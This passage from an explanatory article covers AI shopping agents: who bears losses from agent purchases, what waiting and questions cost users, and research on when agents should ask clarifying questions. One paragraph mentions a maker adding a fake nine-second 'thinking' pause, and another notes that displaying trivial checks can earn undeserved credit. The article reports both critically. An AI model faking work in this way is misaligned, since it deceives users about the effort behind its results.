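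A mistake within the limit is harder to challenge. Nobody can spell out every detail of a task, so an agent has implied authority to do what it reasonably believes the task requires. In the delivery example, someone who pays $95 for a courier when the post office charges $75 has probably acted within their authority, since the parcel had to arrive by 10 a.m. and the price was below $100. An AI agent that books the wrong one of two evening flights might have a similar defence. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. Whether it exceeded its authority might depend on whether eggs were scarce at the time.

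Disputes with the shop and the bank can also turn out differently. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a contract binds the user only if the agent acted within its actual or apparent authority, which may be difficult to establish afterwards. The dispute with the bank depends on whether the user authorised the payment. In the UK, people usually give consent when they authenticate the payment with a PIN or a fingerprint, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled the basket (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). Someone who approves a $400 payment on their phone will therefore find it hard to argue later that it was unauthorised.

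Advance permission makes this less clear. Another Pinsent Masons article considers a user who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month. The user approves the budget but none of the individual purchases, so it is uncertain which, if any, would count as unauthorised. The firm suggests that regulators might split authorisation into stages, beginning with whether the user allowed the agent to act within certain limits at all. Freshfields (2026) finds no guidance on who is liable when an agent exceeds a spending limit, and suggests that regulators might borrow from the treatment of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer.

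Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* makes a similar complaint about the US federal rules on electronic transfers, which recognise only authorised and unauthorised payments. They have no category for a payment where the user asked for something cheap and got something expensive. Worldpay processes payments, so it has an interest in who bears the losses, but its account is consistent with Goodwin's. Chargeflow, which sells help with payment disputes, reports in *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* that Visa's own rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for what their agent's provider does and add no new way to dispute it.

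US contract law has had a rule on errors in automated purchases for much longer, but it was written for a different situation. The rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, and Arizona's version appears in the Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error*. If a person makes an error while dealing with a seller's software, and the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it, they can get out of the transaction. Under the model law, they must promptly report the error, follow the seller's instructions to return or destroy what they received, and not have benefited from it.

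Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop without a review screen might be able to use this rule, but a shopping agent's user probably can't. The rule covers a human's error in dealing with the other side's software, and here the user's own software made the mistake. The general law of mistake and the parties' contract would decide the case instead. The user also can't get out of the contract merely because they never saw the order, since the act recognises contracts that two programs form without a person reviewing the terms.

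Another part of the same section, which may be more useful, covers cases where buyer and seller agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only the buyer followed it. The buyer can then escape the effects of any error the procedure would have caught. This might apply to a shop that agreed to compare each order with the user's signed spending limit but didn't. The shop might argue, however, that the provision covers errors in transmitting an order, not an agent's bad judgement.

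Even a user with a good legal argument may struggle to prove it. FBT Gibbons' *When the AI purchase goes wrong* describes how each party could defend itself. The shop could say that it fulfilled an order it thought it could trust, the payment company that it received the charge through an apparently valid channel, and the AI platform that the agent followed its settings. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found no merchant-signed offer before purchase at any of the four merchants they examined in full. Wherever they could determine a term, the only evidence was the agent's own record of what it had seen. The company that runs the agent may well hold that record, and may also be the company the user blames.

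The EU may settle some of this. The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) reports that it would give consumers "clear rights" when an AI agent buys for them. The Parliament and Council have yet to take positions, and the act would apply only 12 months after entering into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Until the law is clearer, an agent deciding whether to ask should assume that its user will bear the loss, unless the user has a specific right to a refund.

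### Paying for the option to undo

An agent can also make a purchase more reversible before it buys. In the flight example, suppose the user is on a plane and can't answer for six hours. The fare has an even chance of rising by $80 in that time, so waiting to ask costs $40 on average. Booking a non-refundable ticket on the likelier flight loses $30 on average. A refundable ticket costs $20 more. Even if the user would miss one mistake in ten, the refundable ticket adds only about $23 on average, so the agent should choose it if the budget allows.

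If the user could answer in a minute and the fare wouldn't change, the $0.33 question would be much better than the $20 refundable ticket. When the user is away, a free hold is better still, because it keeps the fare and lets the agent ask when the user lands. If everyone forgets about the hold, the user loses the seat but isn't left with the wrong flight, as could happen with a refundable ticket.

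A refundable ticket can also protect the user from problems that no question would reveal, such as a meeting that moves to Monday after the user has confirmed the flight. But agents could rely on refunds too often. Each cancelled booking or returned machine costs the seller money, and Downes notes that many retailers now charge for returns. If agents routinely bought three versions of a product and sent two back, more shops would probably start charging, and undoing a wrong purchase would become more expensive.

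The user can rarely settle doubts about the seller, so using a protected payment method is often better than asking. Suppose the unknown shop offers $16 off the $320 espresso machine for paying by bank transfer, and that money sent to a fraudulent seller this way can't be recovered. With a 10% chance of fraud, buying by transfer is worth $56, compared with about $64 by credit card. The agent should turn down the discount, especially if it suspects that the shop is offering it to steer buyers away from cards.

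## What waiting and questions cost the user

The earlier examples priced a user's time at $20 an hour, whether they were waiting for a check or answering a question. A two-minute check on the seller of a $10 item therefore cost $0.67 and, at a value of $0.71, was barely worth running. But that cost is right only if the user sits and watches. If they are cooking dinner while the agent works, the wait costs them almost nothing, and the check is clearly worth running.

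"Patience" covers four burdens on the user. A user who watches the agent work loses all of that time. A user who does something else in the meantime is affected only by getting the result later, which usually doesn't matter for a coffee machine that will take three days to arrive. An interruption makes the user leave what they were doing and find their way back to it. Answering a question requires the user to read it, think, and tap or type a reply.

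With some assumed times, and $20 an hour throughout, the costs differ widely:

| What the agent does | What the user does | Time lost | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a five-minute check | Watches | 5 min | $1.67 |
| Runs a five-minute check | Cooks, then glances at the result | 10 s | $0.06 |
| Asks a yes-or-no question | Taps an answer, already at the screen | 20 s | $0.11 |
| Asks a yes-or-no question | Stops work, answers, and takes three minutes to get back into it | 3 min 20 s | $1.11 |
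| Asks "What matters to you in a coffee machine?" | Writes a paragraph, already at the screen | 3 min | $1.00 |

A quick question inconveniences a user at the screen much less than a long check does, but the check is less inconvenient when they are busy elsewhere. An agent should therefore ask more readily while it has the user's attention, and do more research on its own once they have left.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites usability guidance that users' attention drifts after about 10 seconds and that they become likely to switch to something else at around 15. So few users will watch a five-minute check from start to finish.

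### When the offer may not wait

Delay can also cost money, even if the user doesn't mind waiting. While the agent checks or waits for a reply, a fare may rise or a product may sell out. The next best option limits the loss. If a $320 espresso machine sells out but the user can still buy one for $400, the delay costs them at most $80.

In the original example, with a 10% chance of fraud and no refund, the imperfect check raised the user's expected gain from $40 to $62. If the offer disappears before the check finishes, the user buys from the established shop and gains nothing. The check is worth running as long as the chance of losing the offer is below about 35%. That chance is nearly always lower for a two-minute check on a coffee machine, but it may be higher for concert tickets on the morning they go on sale.

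A question can take much longer than a check, because the agent has to wait for the reply. Suppose again that the $320 shop is honest but the machine is refurbished, and there is a 70% chance that the user wouldn't mind. Buying without asking is worth 0.7 × $80 − 0.3 × $60 = $38. Buying only if the user agrees is worth 0.7 × $80 = $56, so the question is worth $18 before any costs. Suppose also that interrupting the user is as bad as losing $2, and that the offer has a 5% chance of disappearing in any hour:

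| When the user replies | Interruption and answering | Expected loss from missing the offer | What remains of the $18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 seconds, already at the screen | $0.11 | $0.02 | $17.87 |
| After 2 hours | $2.11 | $5.46 | $10.43 |
| After 8 hours | $2.11 | $18.85 | −$2.96 |

When replies are slow, most of the cost comes from changes in the market. An agent with permission to buy can limit this cost by setting a deadline for the reply. After asking, it is worth waiting another hour if the chance of a reply in that hour is above about 11%, so the agent might wait through a lunch break but not overnight.

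The 5% is an illustration, and the real rate must differ greatly between flights, event tickets and kitchen appliances. A company whose agents look at thousands of offers could measure the rate by recording how many are still available at the same price an hour later. It should count price cuts as well as rises, because waiting costs nothing on average if a fare is as likely to fall by $40 as to rise by $40. A message such as "only 2 left" is weaker evidence than these records, since shops gain from making buyers hurry, and fraudulent shops gain the most.

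### How people react to slow answers

Most of the evidence on how much people mind waiting for AI comes from chatbots. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where two anonymous models answer a visitor's question side by side and the visitor can vote for the better answer. Hard questions tend to get long answers, which take longer to write, so the paper measured how slow each answer was for its model and length rather than simply comparing slow answers with fast ones. It also made a separate estimate using days when one model was slow for everybody.

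Across 324,029 conversations, slower answers did not do detectably better in the votes. The estimate from slow days was compatible with an effect between a loss of 5.4 percentage points and a gain of 1.4 for each doubling of the wait. That rules out a large benefit from slower answers, but not a modest penalty.

About 23% of visitors asked a follow-up question, and each doubling of the wait lowered that share by 1.3 percentage points. Votes can't measure this effect when both answers are slow, because delaying both doesn't change which one wins.

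The share of visitors who asked a follow-up hardly varied among the fastest 80% of conversations, where typical waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, the share was 3.6 percentage points lower than in the fastest tenth.

Chen and colleagues then looked at about 4.4 million replies in WildChat, a public collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations. Slower replies again made people less likely to continue, but most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth. The median reply took only six seconds, so these users may have been used to fast replies. For the newer GPT-4-class models, the estimate based on congestion couldn't be distinguished from zero.

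These figures shouldn't be used to estimate the effect of each extra minute a shopping agent takes. The median visitor to compar:IA waited 26 seconds. Extending the 1.3-point loss per doubling to a ten-minute errand would predict a drop of about six points, but the effect wasn't steady even over the first two minutes, and someone who has gone off to cook isn't waiting in the same way. A visitor who asks nothing more may also have got what they came for. Still, the results suggest that an agent's maker shouldn't rely on satisfaction ratings alone to judge whether the agent's checks take too long.

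A delay can even make a chatbot's answers seem better. Tan and colleagues gave 240 people writing and advice tasks to do with a chatbot that began its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful (about 5.8 on a seven-point scale) than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds did (about 6.1), and as less useful than people who waited 9 seconds did. The delay did not detectably change how often people prompted the chatbot or copied its answers.

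This doesn't necessarily conflict with the French results. Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word, while Chen and colleagues measured the time until the last word. Tan's participants were also paid to finish their tasks, so they had less reason to give up than someone browsing a public website. Still, an agent's maker could exploit the effect by adding a nine-second pause in which the agent checks nothing. Tan and colleagues warn that such pauses can be deceptive, because users credit the system with thinking it hasn't done.

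People who talk to an agent aloud may be less patient. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) tested spoken conversations with characters in virtual reality and found that delays above four seconds made the experience worse. A thinking gesture with a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see" made the agent seem quicker to respond, but a loading icon with a sound had no significant effect. A voice shopping agent that needs a minute to check a seller should probably say so and report back later.

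### Letting the user see the work

Waiting can be more acceptable when people can see what they are waiting for. In *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Buell and Norton had people search for the same trip on a simulated travel website, and everyone got the same flights. During the wait, some people saw only a progress bar, while others also saw which sites the service was searching and the fares it was finding. After waits of 10 to 60 seconds, those who saw the work rated the service's value at about 5.4 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for those who saw only the bar.

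In another experiment, people tried one site that gave instant results and another that made them wait. When the slow site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after a minute.

Chen and colleagues found something similar in their French data. To save money, compar:IA sometimes reused a stored answer, which appeared almost at once instead of word by word. Excluding ties, the same text won 57% of votes when visitors watched it being written, but only 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors also called it incorrect more often when it appeared at once. They may have given it less credit for effort, or they may have found text easier to follow as it appeared word by word. The data can't separate the two explanations.

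A shopping agent that lists its checks would probably benefit in the same way, at least during short waits, but its users might not judge accurately how good those checks were. Buell and Norton also varied whether the travel site searched 3 sites or 36. People noticed the difference, but it had no statistically significant effect on how much they valued the service. An agent that displayed three trivial checks might therefore get about as much credit as one that had investigated the seller properly.

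Showing users the work can also make them rate a service lower when the result is poor. On a simulated dating site, people who watched a 15-second search and then got an unattractive match rated the service at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 3.2 when the same match appeared instantly. A shopping agent may face this problem whenever it rightly decides to stop. A user who watches it check a dozen shops and buy nothing may see only a long search with a poor result, even if the agent has saved them from a fraud.

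A shopping agent can report findings that change the user's mind, while the travel site's list of airlines shows only that the service is busy. For example, "This shop's registered address doesn't exist" gives the user a reason not to buy, unlike a progress message such as "Checking seller 4 of 12". For a long errand, a short report of such findings is also likely to be more useful than a running display. In Buell and Norton's experiments, the benefit of visible work began to decline after 30 seconds for flight searches and 15 seconds for dating searches.

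### Interrupting someone who is busy

When an errand takes minutes, the user has probably turned to something else, so a question interrupts them. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that people finished interrupted tasks in less time than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. They seem to have made up for the interruptions by working faster, but reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort.

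If we counted only lost working time, the interruptions in this experiment would seem harmless, or even helpful. The three minutes in the first table are therefore a poor measure of how much an interruption burdens the user. A better measure might be how much users would pay to avoid one, though this too would vary with what they were doing.

The timing of an interruption also matters. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) interrupted people at different moments in a computer task, chosen by predicting how much attention each step would require. The timing affected people's emotional state and how favourably they judged the interrupting system. A shopping agent usually can't see what its user is concentrating on, but it may have access to their calendar.

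Suppose the user is in a meeting for another hour, and an interruption now is as bad as losing $20. Asking about the refurbished machine immediately is worth about $36, even if they reply at once, while buying it without asking is worth $38. If the agent waits until the meeting ends to ask, the interruption is only as bad as losing $2, but there is a 5% chance of losing the offer, so waiting is worth about $51. The agent should wait unless the offer has more than about a 28% chance of disappearing during the meeting.

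### Good questions and poor ones

In 2020, Zou, Kanoulas and Liu knew of no study that had measured how willing or able people were to answer questions from a search or recommendation system (*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*). *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), a large user study of web search, later found that high-quality questions improved people's performance and satisfaction. Low-quality and middling questions made things worse, to the point that showing no question might have been better.

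Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, give "What song information are you looking for?" as an example of a low-quality question. It leaves the user to narrow down the request. The shopping equivalent would be asking "What kind of coffee machine do you want?" when the agent could ask whether the user would accept a refurbished one for $80 less. The researchers found that a good follow-up question could repair some of the damage from an earlier poor one, but showing only good questions worked better and took less effort. Poorly formulated questions can also confuse users, according to *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

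These results don't contradict the theorem that free information can't have negative value, because the theorem assumes a decision maker who can ignore useless information without effort. Working out what a vague question means takes effort, and the agent can also misread a vague reply. A fixed penalty per question therefore isn't enough to rule out poor questions, since some do harm beyond the time they take.

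Evidence from web search probably understates how much a poor question from a shopping agent inconveniences the user. A search page can show a question alongside the results, and *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) points out that other parts of the page may satisfy the user. Searchers can scroll past a question they dislike, but a shopping agent's user can't skip one if the agent won't continue without an answer.

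### How questions affect what users check

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, directly tested questions about shopping and travel. It gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, planning a trip to New York and buying a smart lock, each with three firm requirements. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options, and the assistant used their answers. The others got a recommendation straight away. Every participant got three recommendations, two of which broke one of the stated requirements.

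Answering the questions seemed to be little burden. Only 17% agreed that the questions took extra effort, and those who answered them were more satisfied with the assistant and felt it understood them better. These results are probably close to the best case, because the researchers used a language model to write three candidates for each question and kept only the one they rated highest.

The questions also made people less careful afterwards. Those who had answered them spent an average of 55 seconds reading a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also accepted more of the correct ones (76% against 61%), so accepting more readily wasn't always a mistake. The two groups' ratings of how much they trusted the assistant didn't differ detectably.

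People were especially likely to miss mistakes in the part of the decision that a question had covered. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake there and 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. In the smart lock task, for example, the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves. It then recommended a lock they could install, as they had asked, but it would take two weeks to arrive and they needed it within one.

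Asking questions can lead users to accept more faulty proposals, a cost they don't notice when answering. Suppose one in ten of an agent's proposals breaks a requirement, and accepting a faulty one costs $60 to put right. If asking questions raises the share of faulty proposals that the user accepts by 13 percentage points, the extra mistakes cost an average of $0.78 per proposal. Tapping answers to two questions costs only about $0.22 of the user's time. The user also spends less time reading, which saves about $0.14, though they would have spent some of that time catching mistakes.

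The experiment can't show whether the questions made people less careful or whether a recommendation tailored to their answers just looked more convincing. People also weren't spending their own money, and might have read more closely if they had been. But the result is still relevant to the flight booked with free cancellation, where asking first was worthwhile if the user would miss more than one in 150 of the agent's mistakes. People accepted 39% of the faulty recommendations even when they were asked no questions and were told to compare each recommendation with the requirements.

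Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant itself should check more carefully wherever it has asked a question. After asking whether the user will install the lock, a shopping agent could recheck the delivery date before recommending a lock. This check takes none of the user's attention and covers the part of the purchase where they are least likely to catch a mistake.

### Asking several questions at once

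An agent that assigns the same cost to every question will also miss the saving from asking several together. Suppose an interruption costs $2 and each answer costs $0.11. Asking three questions separately costs $6.33, while asking them in one message costs $2.33.

When the agent asks several questions at once, one answer may make another question unnecessary. If the user says they would never buy a refurbished machine, the agent doesn't need to ask how long its warranty should be. But with these figures, adding a second question to the first message is better for the user on average whenever there is more than about a 5% chance that the agent would otherwise have to come back and ask it. If the user is already at the screen, a follow-up question doesn't interrupt them, so the agent can ask one question at a time and let each answer determine the next.

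Combining questions has limits too. A busy user may put off answering a message with ten questions until the evening. With a 5% chance per hour of losing the $320 machine, that delay could easily be worse for the user than a second interruption.

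## How language-model agents estimate whether to ask

In the calculations so far, the agent already had its probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the user would accept a refurbished machine. A working agent has to estimate them itself, usually by prompting a language model. It also has to think of questions, predict the answers and decide how much an interruption matters. Researchers have tried four main ways of doing this, which differ mostly in how much calculation they involve.

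### Four rules for asking

The simplest method is a prompt that tells the model to ask when it needs to. The model writes out some reasoning and then asks or acts. It doesn't calculate anything, so nobody can tell how much weight it gave to the user's time or the consequences of a mistake.

With a confidence threshold, the agent keeps asking until its probability of having the right action reaches a fixed level, such as 90%. This rule doesn't determine what to ask. Nor can the agent tell from a single probability whether to ask the user or look something up, a distinction that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also draws.

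Expected information gain measures how much a question should reduce the agent's uncertainty about what the user wants. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ P(θ) × log₂ P(θ)

Here each value of θ is something the user might want. Two equally likely possibilities give an entropy of one bit, and four give two bits. A question's expected gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. The agent asks the question with the largest expected gain, and stops asking when it is certain enough or has asked a fixed number of questions.

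The fourth rule is to ask a question when its value of information, which counts only the expected improvement in the purchase, outweighs the burden of asking it.

Information gain and value of information can favour different questions. Suppose the agent is considering the refurbished $320 machine from an honest shop. It could ask which of four drinks the user makes most often, or whether the user would accept a refurbished machine. The machine makes all four drinks equally well.

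| Question | Expected answers | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which drink do you make most often? | Four, equally likely | 2 bits | $0 |
| Would you accept a refurbished machine? | 70% yes, 30% no | 0.88 bits | $18 |

The question about drinks has the larger information gain, but the agent would buy the same machine whatever the answer. The agent could leave drinks off its list of uncertainties, but it would first have to work out what affects the purchase, which is much of the work of calculating the value of information. Even then, information gain would count a doubt about a $5 difference the same as a doubt about a $500 one.

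Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain equals the value of information only when the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the user's true intent, asking carries no penalty, and acting reveals nothing. These conditions describe something close to a guessing game, in which the agent is rewarded for identifying the user's intent. A shopper wants a good coffee machine, whether or not the agent learns how they take their coffee.

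A fact can change how well a decision turns out without being worth asking about. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, give the example of a factory choosing a blend of ingredients for candy. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so a planner loses nothing by not knowing the price. Similarly, a delivery surcharge that both shops add to a coffee machine would raise what the buyer pays without changing which shop is the better choice.

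Current models are poor at recognising on their own which missing facts matter. Tang and colleagues gave them 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, in which a simulated colleague knew facts that were missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but didn't. The three models that asked questions regularly, including GPT-6.1 Sol, uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32–41% of those that didn't. GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had every fact from the start, but when it had to ask for the missing ones, its first plan was unworkable in 58% of the tasks.

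A small model may ask at the wrong times. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) prompted a seven-billion-parameter model to either answer queries about financial tables or ask for clarification. It asked for clarification on about 41% of the clear queries and only 33% of the ambiguous ones.

### Calculating the value of a question step by step

Dong and colleagues use a language model to estimate each part of the value-of-information formula. For the refurbished machine, their procedure would go as follows:

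1. The agent lists what the user might want and prompts the model for probabilities. Suppose it gets a 70% chance that the user would accept a refurbished machine and a 30% chance that they want a new one.
2. It finds the best action on those probabilities. As before, buying the refurbished machine is worth $38, and buying the new one for $400 is worth zero.
3. It writes a few candidate questions, each with a fixed set of answers.
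4. It predicts how a user with each intent would reply. Suppose that 90% of users who would accept a refurbished machine say so, while the others say they would prefer a new one. Users who want a new machine always say so. The chance of a "yes" is then 63%.
5. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation, prompts the model for new probabilities, and finds the best action again. After a "yes", the refurbished machine is worth $80. After a "no", there is still a 19% chance that the user would be happy with it, but the agent should buy the new one.
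6. It averages over the answers and subtracts the value of acting now. That gives 0.63 × $80 − $38 = $12.40. With a question cost of $2, the net value is $10.40, so the agent should ask.

When the user replies, the agent updates its probabilities and goes through the steps again, up to a maximum number of questions.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the effect of stakes with two guessing games in which each question costs 0.05. In the first, correctly identifying an animal is worth 1. After eight questions the agent was only 55% confident in its guess, an alpaca, but it stopped because another question no longer seemed worth the cost. If it had kept asking until it was 90% confident, it would have gone on to question 17 and given the same answer. In the second game, a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10. If the agent had stopped at 90% confidence, it would have asked nine questions and chosen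 the wrong disease. Instead, it put the value of another question at 0.70 and continued for several more rounds, during which its diagnosis changed.

### Results in games, flights and shopping

The researchers tested the method with two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The animal game had 100 possible animals, and the medical one had 15 diseases and used real conversations between doctors and patients. In a flight test, the agent saw five of a user's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. For the shopping test, the researchers removed details from requests in WebShop, a simulated online store, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt". A language model then scored how well the purchase matched the original request.

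Dong and colleagues compared their method with four alternatives: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, asking when needed, and stopping at a confidence threshold. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold and used whichever did best. They report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Their detailed results include several narrow losses, so "matched" presumably allows for small differences.

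The benefit is clearest in the flight test. GPT-4.1 earned an average reward of 0.17 when it asked no questions and 0.36 when it always asked four. With the value-of-information method, it also earned 0.36 but asked only 1.5 questions on average.

In the guessing games, GPT-4.1, when prompted to ask as needed, asked about 18 questions per animal and six per diagnosis, even though a diagnosis was worth ten times as much. It got 68% of the animals and 53% of the diagnoses right. The value-of-information agent asked about 12 questions per animal and eight per diagnosis, and got 76% of the animals and 78% of the diagnoses right. Comparing question counts between the games makes the prompt look slightly worse than it is, because 100 animals take more questions to tell apart than 15 diseases.

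The shopping results are less impressive. On a scale where a perfect purchase scores 1, the method and a 90% threshold both scored 0.60 with a deduction of 0.01 per question. With a deduction of 0.05, never asking scored slightly higher than the method (0.54 against 0.52). If a perfect purchase is worth $80 more to the user than a useless one, those deductions equal 80 cents and $4 per question.

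Dong and colleagues also varied the cost over a wider range, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and both guessing games. The scores fit a total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, which would be 20 if every guess were right and questions were free:

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value-of-information agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 90% threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
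| 0.05 | Always five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 50% threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never asking | 0 | −0.96 |

The method did best at a cost of 0.05 per question, although a separate table in the paper gives a smaller lead for the same model and cost (4.05 against 3.79). At 0.10 and above, it asked too many questions. At 0.20, five questions cancel out the reward for a correct animal, and the agent would have done better by asking nothing.

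An agent that asks too much must be overestimating the value of the answers. Looking only one step ahead can't explain the extra questions, because Hay and colleagues proved that an agent that does so with accurate estimates may stop too early but never too late.

The alpaca game suggests how large the overestimate can be. When 100 animals are equally likely, a yes-or-no question can at best double the chance of a correct guess, from 1% to 2%, so on its own it is worth 0.01. Near the start of the game, the agent valued a question at 0.26. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, an agent that accurately valued each question on its own would never ask the first one, even though a series of questions would identify the animal. The overestimate therefore probably helped when the penalty was low, because it partly offset the error of looking only one question ahead. When the penalty is high, the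 overestimate makes the agent ask questions that it should skip.

An agent that picks the question with the highest estimated value will also tend to overestimate that value. Suppose five questions are each worth $1, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $1. The highest of the five estimates will average about $2.16, so an agent that counts each question as costing $2 will usually ask one worth only $1. Makers could reduce this error by having the agent estimate the chosen question's value a second time before asking it.

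### Acting first and being corrected

In Dong and colleagues' method, the interaction ends when the agent acts. REVOIR, the agent that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, also considers what the user might do next. It writes up to five guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. It then generates five questions and simulates a reply to each question under each guess, which makes up to 25 imagined exchanges before it asks anything. Finally, it compares two values:

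Value of asking = expected result of acting after the answer − cost of the question and answer

Value of acting = expected result of acting now + chance of a correction × (expected result of acting again − cost of the correction)

REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of the agent's most likely guess. An agent that is 80% sure which Friday flight the user means would expect a correction 20% of the time. This assumes the user notices every mistake. In the tests, the only burden counted for a correction was the words the user and agent exchanged. A shopping agent would also have to count the cost of undoing the first purchase.

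The researchers tested the effect of corrections on ambiguous factual questions, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. On its most generous setting, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When the simulated user could correct that answer, REVOIR asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. A version that maximised information gain hardly adapted. It asked 9.1 questions when its first answer was final, and 8.5 when it could be corrected, with 1.7 corrections.

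The reduction depended on how many questions REVOIR asked to begin with. On the tightest setting, REVOIR went from 1.9 questions to one question and 1.25 corrections, so the user had to step in slightly more often. At its best, information gain produced slightly better answers than REVOIR (0.58 against 0.57 out of 1), but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR.

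People may be less reliable than the simulated user at correcting an agent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read logged conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The people agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. In ten cases they accepted an answer that the simulated user had rejected, and six of those answers conflicted with the user's intended meaning. A shopping agent that relied on people to correct it would have missed those six mistakes.

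REVOIR did better in a simulated kitchen, where an agent prepares meals for people with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task, and needed only about a fifth as many questions. REVOIR needed no training, but its prompt included other people's preferences as examples. Without those examples, it satisfied 50–52%, about the same as an agent that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions. A shopping agent could probably also ask fewer questions if it knew what similar customers wanted.

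### Does more reasoning help?

More reasoning alone may not help an agent judge when to ask. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 mini, which decided for itself when to ask, it asked very few questions above the "low" setting, and its answers didn't consistently improve. The researchers suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to try to write a better answer rather than to consider whether it had understood the request.

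*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) found the opposite with a different model and task. Raising Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro from medium to high effort increased the share of ambiguities it recognised from 37% to 47%. Even at high effort, it missed more than half. The model was searching in that test, so its search results could show that more than one thing fitted the request. Shopping agents also search, so this result may be the more relevant one.

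Instead of asking which meaning the user intended, some models answer for several at once. When a user asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions. With the same model, direct answers like this scored higher than every method that asked questions. A shopping agent can similarly show a shortlist, but it can't cover several meanings once it has to buy one product.

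### Training a model to ask

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a larger agent. After each exchange, they measured the probability the model assigned to the text of the user's true goal. The reward was the increase in the logarithm of that probability since before the question, averaged over the pieces of text in the goal, and it was zero if the model asked nothing.

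In one example, a customer wants to exchange black trainers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the new shoes, which they had already described, scored −0.05. Asking how they wanted to pay revealed the gift card and scored 0.65, because the answer nearly doubled the average probability of each piece of the goal.

This reward counts every detail of the goal equally, whether or not it affects the purchase. That does little harm in customer-service tasks, because the agent usually needs the order number, the size and the payment method to finish the job, and the researchers had removed descriptions of the customers' personalities from the goals.

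In tests on simulated retail and airline customer service with five different agents, the model raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%, asking 1.2 questions per task. Most of the gain came from airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 percentage points even though the model had been trained only on retail tasks. In retail, success rose by 1.4 points, or fewer than two of the 115 test tasks per agent. An untrained model several times larger asked more than twice as many questions and slightly lowered average success.

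One of the agents succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without questions, 17.8% with the trained model, and 18% when the customer explained everything at the start. Better questions could therefore hardly have helped it further. Most of its remaining failures came from how it used the information.

The question can also come too late, because the trained model considers asking only after the agent has used a tool, and a tool call can be a purchase. In one airline task, the customer offered "up to $600" for an upgrade without making clear whether that was the price of the upgrade or the total. The question about the budget came after the agent had bought the upgrade. A shopping agent that uses this method would need to run it before any step that spends money.

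Li and colleagues trained their seven-billion-parameter model with a similar reward for useful questions, plus a bonus for asking when a query was ambiguous and a penalty for asking when it was clear. The model then asked questions in response to 87% of the ambiguous queries and 26% of the clear ones. Without the bonus and penalty, it did so for only 17% of the ambiguous queries, so the reward for useful questions alone didn't teach it when to ask. The bonus and penalty require someone to label each query as clear or ambiguous, and a shop's records of past orders are unlikely to contain such labels.

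### When the agent's probabilities are wrong

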